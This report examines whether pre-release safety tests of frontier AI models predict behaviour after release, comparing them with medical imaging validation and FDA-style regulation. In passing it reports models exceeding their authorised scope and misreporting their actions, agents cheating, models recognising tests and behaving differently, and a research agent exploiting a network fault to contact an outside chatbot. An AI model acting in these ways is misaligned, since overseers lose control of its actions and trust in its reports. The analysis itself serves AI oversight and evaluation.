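In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour tests. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether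 it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported its actions, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

The tests clearly influenced a decision that was costly for the company. They also compared the new model with one already in use, which is easier than estimating how often a model will misbehave after release. The comparison can still be right if both models face the same scenarios and the scenarios exaggerate their misbehaviour equally. But Anthropic's two replications ranked models differently, so such a comparison is safer when several kinds of test agree.

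OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have behaved badly in use. Screening clinics find out about false alarms sooner than about missed disease, but with frontier models, misses are found sooner. When a safety test wrongly passes a model, the public can observe how the model behaves after release, whereas a wrongly rejected model is not released. Post-release incident records will therefore reveal some of the tests' misses but almost none of their false alarms.

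A developer who retrains a failed model and tests it again also has the problem of reusing a test set. If an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing and the developer tests five unsafe versions in a row, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass. Using new scenarios for each attempt would prevent developers from fitting a model to the old ones, but an unsafe version could still pass by luck. Requiring each new version to pass a second test as well would make this less likely, as long as the two tests do not miss the same failures.

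## Whether the medical evidence carries over to frontier models

Retinal classifiers and frontier models have both behaved differently in use from how they behaved in tests. The same argument applies to both:

1. A test samples a system's behaviour under the conditions of the test.
2. The conditions of use differ from the test conditions in ways that matter.
3. Behaviour under test conditions does not determine behaviour under the conditions of use.
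4. A pass by itself therefore does not certify that failures in use will stay within a stated limit.

Anyone who wants to rely on the result in another setting needs further evidence about how the two settings are connected. This does not mean that the system will fail or that the test was useless.

### The evidence for each premise

It takes little evidence to show that a test is only a sample. A mathematical proof could cover every possible input, but benchmarks, red-teaming and staged scenarios cover only a limited number. Tests of frontier models are often not random samples either, because testers usually write the scenarios themselves. The 3/n rule therefore does not strictly apply, since it assumes random draws from a defined source.

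Differences between testing and use clearly matter in some cases. When Thiringer and colleagues changed only the scanner, some slides got a different label. For frontier models, the best evidence also comes from controlled experiments. People using a chatbot identified far fewer conditions than the models did alone, and in Vaid's experiments agents became much more likely to cheat after a single cheat by a teammate was accepted. These results support the premise without relying on evidence from the use of AI in clinics.

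But researchers chose those conditions because they expected them to matter, so the results do not show how often a change of setting alters a frontier model's behaviour. Medicine has somewhat better evidence on frequency. In the review of 86 radiology algorithms, 24% did substantially worse on external data.

The lesion and tint rules scored identically on the old camera and very differently on the new one, which is enough to prove that test behaviour does not determine later behaviour. The same reasoning applies to systems other than image classifiers. A test score can still be a good predictor, as it was for the thousands of models that fell along a line. But researchers needed results from the new setting to find that line, and those results are the further evidence that the conclusion calls for. There is little evidence on how well test scores predict later behaviour in frontier models.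 Anthropic's two exercises ranked eight models in unrelated orders, which is a reason for caution, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

So the conclusion holds for frontier models, but the size of the accuracy losses in medical imaging does not carry over. The cervical classifier's loss of accuracy on a new phone does not predict how much more often a chatbot will give harmful answers after release.

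### Objections

The argument also applies to tests of people, yet we rely on many of them. A driving test samples less than an hour of driving, but people who pass are allowed to drive almost anywhere. We accept this because we have a lot of other evidence about how people drive after passing. The WHO exam likewise worked better for microscopists than for the automated microscope. Developers could build a similar record for AI by comparing each model's test results with its behaviour after release. This record would help with a new model only to the extent that it resembled earlier ones, and even networks trained identically except for the random seed can behave differently on images from a new camera.

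Another objection is that frontier models learn from far more varied data than a retinal classifier, so fewer situations should be new to them. Medical imaging offers some support for this. In the tests by Chai and colleagues, a broadly trained foundation model lost much less accuracy on slides from many hospitals than an older type of network did. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MedSegX, a model that outlines organs and other structures in medical images. After training on 39 organs and 10 types of imaging, it did well on groups of patients absent from its training data. But Muneer and colleagues report that foundation models for classifying disease often do much worse on outside data.

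Broad training reduced the loss in these examples, but frontier models have a much broader range of uses. A retinal classifier receives only retinal photographs, while a frontier model may have to run a server for a day or advise someone in pain. Broader training would not have supplied the symptoms that some users left out in the Oxford study. Broad training data is also harder to check for coverage, because nobody can easily list the situations in a very large collection of text the way a developer can list the cameras behind a set of retinal photographs.

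Some medical systems, such as the retinal system in southern India, were accurate in routine use. This is compatible with the argument, which leaves open whether a system will do better or worse in a new setting. Researchers could establish the Indian system's accuracy only by having experts regrade images from the clinics.

The successes are still a good reason not to assume the worst about every new setting. Rudzicz (2026) warns in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* that people can generalise too readily from bad examples, and that patients without access to a specialist may then miss out on eye screening. Rudzicz cites a review of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, 81% of which reported a positive main result. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, so they are stronger evidence that AI can help at some sites than that a given product will help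 at a new one. There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. Of 4,609 papers on their use in clinical medicine, only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Safety testers also search for the worst behaviour they can provoke, while an accuracy study reports an average. A pass therefore counts for more in a safety test, if the search is good enough. If every kind of input that causes a failure is at least 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, the density-ratio bound implies that the failure rate in use is at most a thousandth of the rate in the test. In that case, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate in use below about one in a million.

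The word "every" is hard to justify. A search turns up more of the failures that testers have thought of, but it can miss others altogether. Anthropic's exercises, for example, left out the conditions under which Mythos 5 later misbehaved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares red-teaming with bank stress tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

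### What is harder about frontier models

Medical studies usually have a better reference standard than evaluations of frontier models. Researchers can check a cervical classifier against biopsies and a retinal one against a panel of specialists, although even the specialists disagree. Some tests of frontier models, such as capture-the-flag tasks, have a clearer answer than either of these, because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. But whether an agent took a reasonable risk is a matter of judgment. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had to decide whether lower costs justified missing more infections. Testers who disagree about which risks are reasonable could get different failure rates from the same transcripts.

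Drug regulators also know most of the harms they need to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which has standard measurements and well-developed probability models. Some possible harms from frontier AI have never happened, and perhaps nobody has imagined them yet.

Other harms are easy to imagine but too rare to sample. Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful once in a million uses. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n, which gives these results:

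| Number of uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost certain |

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a developer who runs 100,000 trials will probably not see it, but should expect it 1,000 times in a billion uses. If all the trials pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the 3/n rule, or 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Even this bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use.

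Medical accuracy studies mostly measure failures far more common than one in a million. If a retinal system misses 3% of severe cases, a few hundred severe cases will usually reveal the problem. A one-in-a-million failure would more likely than not never occur in the 600,000 screenings in India, and if it did, it would normally harm one patient. A single failure by a frontier model can affect more than one person or system. Fifteen real systems installed the malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident.

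Automatic grading makes it practical to run three million trials, but most of its alarms would be false. If the grader detected 90% of real failures and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 alarms, of which about three would be real. People could check that many alarms, so the plan could work. But testers need examples of the failure to measure the grader's detection rate, and they may have none if the failure has never happened.

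Unlike a retinal classifier, a frontier model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so even a large random sample of tasks could give a misleading result.

In other ways, frontier models are easier to study. Testers can repeat a run thousands of times or change one clue in a transcript without recruiting patients. A developer that hosts its own model can also watch how people use it, whereas a screening programme may have to wait years to learn which patients it missed. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in almost all internal and external uses, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A developer can't monitor use this way when it publishes a model for others to run on their own computers.

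### For and against an FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) considers how a regulator could oversee foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, much as the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices. The FDA requires developers to get their test protocols approved, which makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The institute also wants assessments to cover where people will use a system and how competent those users are. Such an assessment might have revealed the problem in the Oxford chatbot study.

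AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) supports checks before release. It also supports the FDA's practice of assessing effectiveness as well as safety, which lets regulators weigh a product's benefits against its risks. But it does not present the agency as a "shining beacon", because regulatory hurdles can hinder competition between companies.

In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a possible order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared the idea to FDA drug review. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the comparison misplaced because drugs act physically on the body, while AI models are closer to software, publishing or speech, for which the United States has long rejected advance approval. Castro also expects long delays, because safety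 reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce new models within months. Castro adds that officials could use the approval process to favour or punish companies, and that models from abroad would remain available online. Castro would instead strengthen cybersecurity and increase funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in partnership with developers. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise warns that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish politically disfavoured companies.

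The comparison with publishing fits a chatbot's answers better than it fits an agent that can break into a computer. Evidence from clinics cannot settle the concerns about delay and political pressure, which depend on how a government would use its power, but it is relevant to the phrase "proven safe". If passing an evaluation does not prove that a general-purpose model is safe, a law requiring such proof would either block every model or treat weaker evidence as proof.

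Carpenter and Ezell ask what FDA-style approval needs in order to work, without taking a side on whether it is desirable. The product must be clearly defined, and regulators must be able to measure its risks and observe the tests. A drug is a particular molecule, but a company can change a model's behaviour by training it further or placing it inside new software. It is then unclear whether regulators should treat it as a new product. They add that frontier AI might meet these conditions in future.

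Regulators who copied the FDA would also copy its weaknesses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the agency's review before sale as stronger than its monitoring afterwards, though it adds that recalls suggest the review misses some safety problems. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study those drugs further. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends inspecting AI devices after deployment if there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. If passing an evaluation before release does not certify a system, monitoring after release is the part of device regulation that most needs to be strong.

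The FDA also has little experience with this technology. No medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests combining benchmarks with clinical confirmation before such a device reaches patients. Companies might also be able to submit a file about a foundation model, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Each device's maker would still have to show that the device was safe and effective. This fits the argument, because evidence about a model would count only alongside evidence about a particular use.

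### Stated uses and retesting

A medical device has an intended use, which covers the task, the patients and the setting. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) explains that the intended use also determines whether American and European device rules apply to a general-purpose language model. A stated use can expose a mismatch before anyone runs the system, for example if a clinic does not dilate pupils but the developers tested only dilated eyes. The system can still make errors within its stated use, and people can still use it in other ways.

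An honest statement of use for a frontier model open to the public would be too broad to test. Stating a use works better for products built on such models, because their uses can be much narrower, such as choosing an acne treatment from a short list.

Retesting after every change could catch a faulty update or a new tool that alters a model's behaviour. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the change plans that device makers agree with the FDA in advance can cover retraining or compatibility with a new scanner, but a change that introduces new risks needs a fresh review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the agency's guidance also calls for developers to keep test data separate, which makes it harder to fit an update to the test.

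Frontier models can change in many more ways than medical imaging models. If a customer can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 combinations, before counting different instructions or other agents. Developers have to choose which combinations to retest, and they may choose the wrong ones. Retesting also misses changes outside the product, such as the arrival of a new group of users.

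### Local acceptance tests

A hospital can test a system on its own cases before adopting it. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test at a community health system in Ontario. The researchers collected 410 chest X-rays, of which 250 were chosen at random and the rest were of poor quality or showed rare, dangerous or otherwise difficult cases. They tested one outside developer's model and three models trained on public data. Sensitivity was 20.7% lower than the developers had reported, and specificity was 10.5% lower. For critical findings, the gap in sensitivity was 43.4%. The test needed only about 1% of the X-rays the site takes each year.

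Stricter requirements take more cases to test. The team calculated that if a system's true sensitivity is 95%, a test with 68 abnormal images has an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity exceeds 85%. For the same chance of showing that it exceeds 90%, the test needs 203 abnormal images.

A company could test a frontier model in the same way on a few hundred of its own tasks. This would catch frequent errors that a general benchmark missed, but a few hundred tasks would almost never reveal a one-in-a-million failure. Short tasks would also miss problems that appear only after hundreds of actions.

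*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses. The model receives real requests, and staff record its outputs without acting on them. Rudzicz ranks evidence from such silent trials just below evidence from a live clinical trial or monitored deployment. A silent trial can catch failures on unexpected requests without putting patients at risk, but it cannot show how people would respond to the answers. It also suits agents poorly, because an agent's next step often depends on the result of its last one, such as a reply to an email, and in a silent trial nobody sends the email.

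### Staged release

Checks on a new system can loosen in stages. Suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. If the AI makes a serious error with 1% of patients and physicians recognise every error, they have a 63% chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing by then. The short list limits the harm from such an error. But if physicians see only the information the AI received, they could miss mistakes caused by a symptom the patient didn't mention.

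OpenAI first uses a new model in isolated research, then gives it to staff, and finally releases it to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, a safety review before each move covers both the model and its safeguards. During staff use, the model can access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so this stage can reveal behaviour that did not appear in isolation. OpenAI has paused internal use of one model after incidents of such behaviour and built new tests from them. Before public release, the company reviews the alerts from staff use, and outside testers examine its most capable models.

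Employees are still a poor sample of the public. Few of them want to use a model to commit a crime, so staff use can miss failures that malicious users would provoke. This resembles prevalence shift, with harmful intent in place of disease.

Releasing a model to a small share of the public first would help developers catch rare failures. In the one-in-a-million example, the first 1% of a billion uses would produce about ten failures, while the other 99% would produce about 990 if nobody intervened. Even if monitoring detected only one failure in ten, the developer would have a 63% chance of noticing at least one during the first stage. This is reasonable if people can tolerate ten failures, but not if a single failure could kill many people.

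Someone also has to act on the warning. In September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order.

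### Safety cases and outside auditors

A safety case can expose an unchecked assumption because the developer has to explain why the test results, safeguards and monitoring together make a system safe enough for a defined use. If the people running Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises had had to show evidence that the models had no internet access, someone might have found the live connection.

A safety case can still miss a danger that nobody thought to include. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) questions whether the method suits frontier AI, because engineers designed it for mature technical systems and it loses value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement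 learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The developer also has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion.

Outside auditors have less to gain from that conclusion. With full access to a company's records, they could find an omitted test result, an untested update or a calculation error like the one in the Chandigarh study. If they check only whether the company followed its own procedures, they will miss any danger those procedures don't cover. They also need common standards. OpenAI supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments.

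Auditors have a reason to avoid displeasing the companies that hire them. Banking has stronger outside scrutiny. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds of indicators about each bank every quarter.
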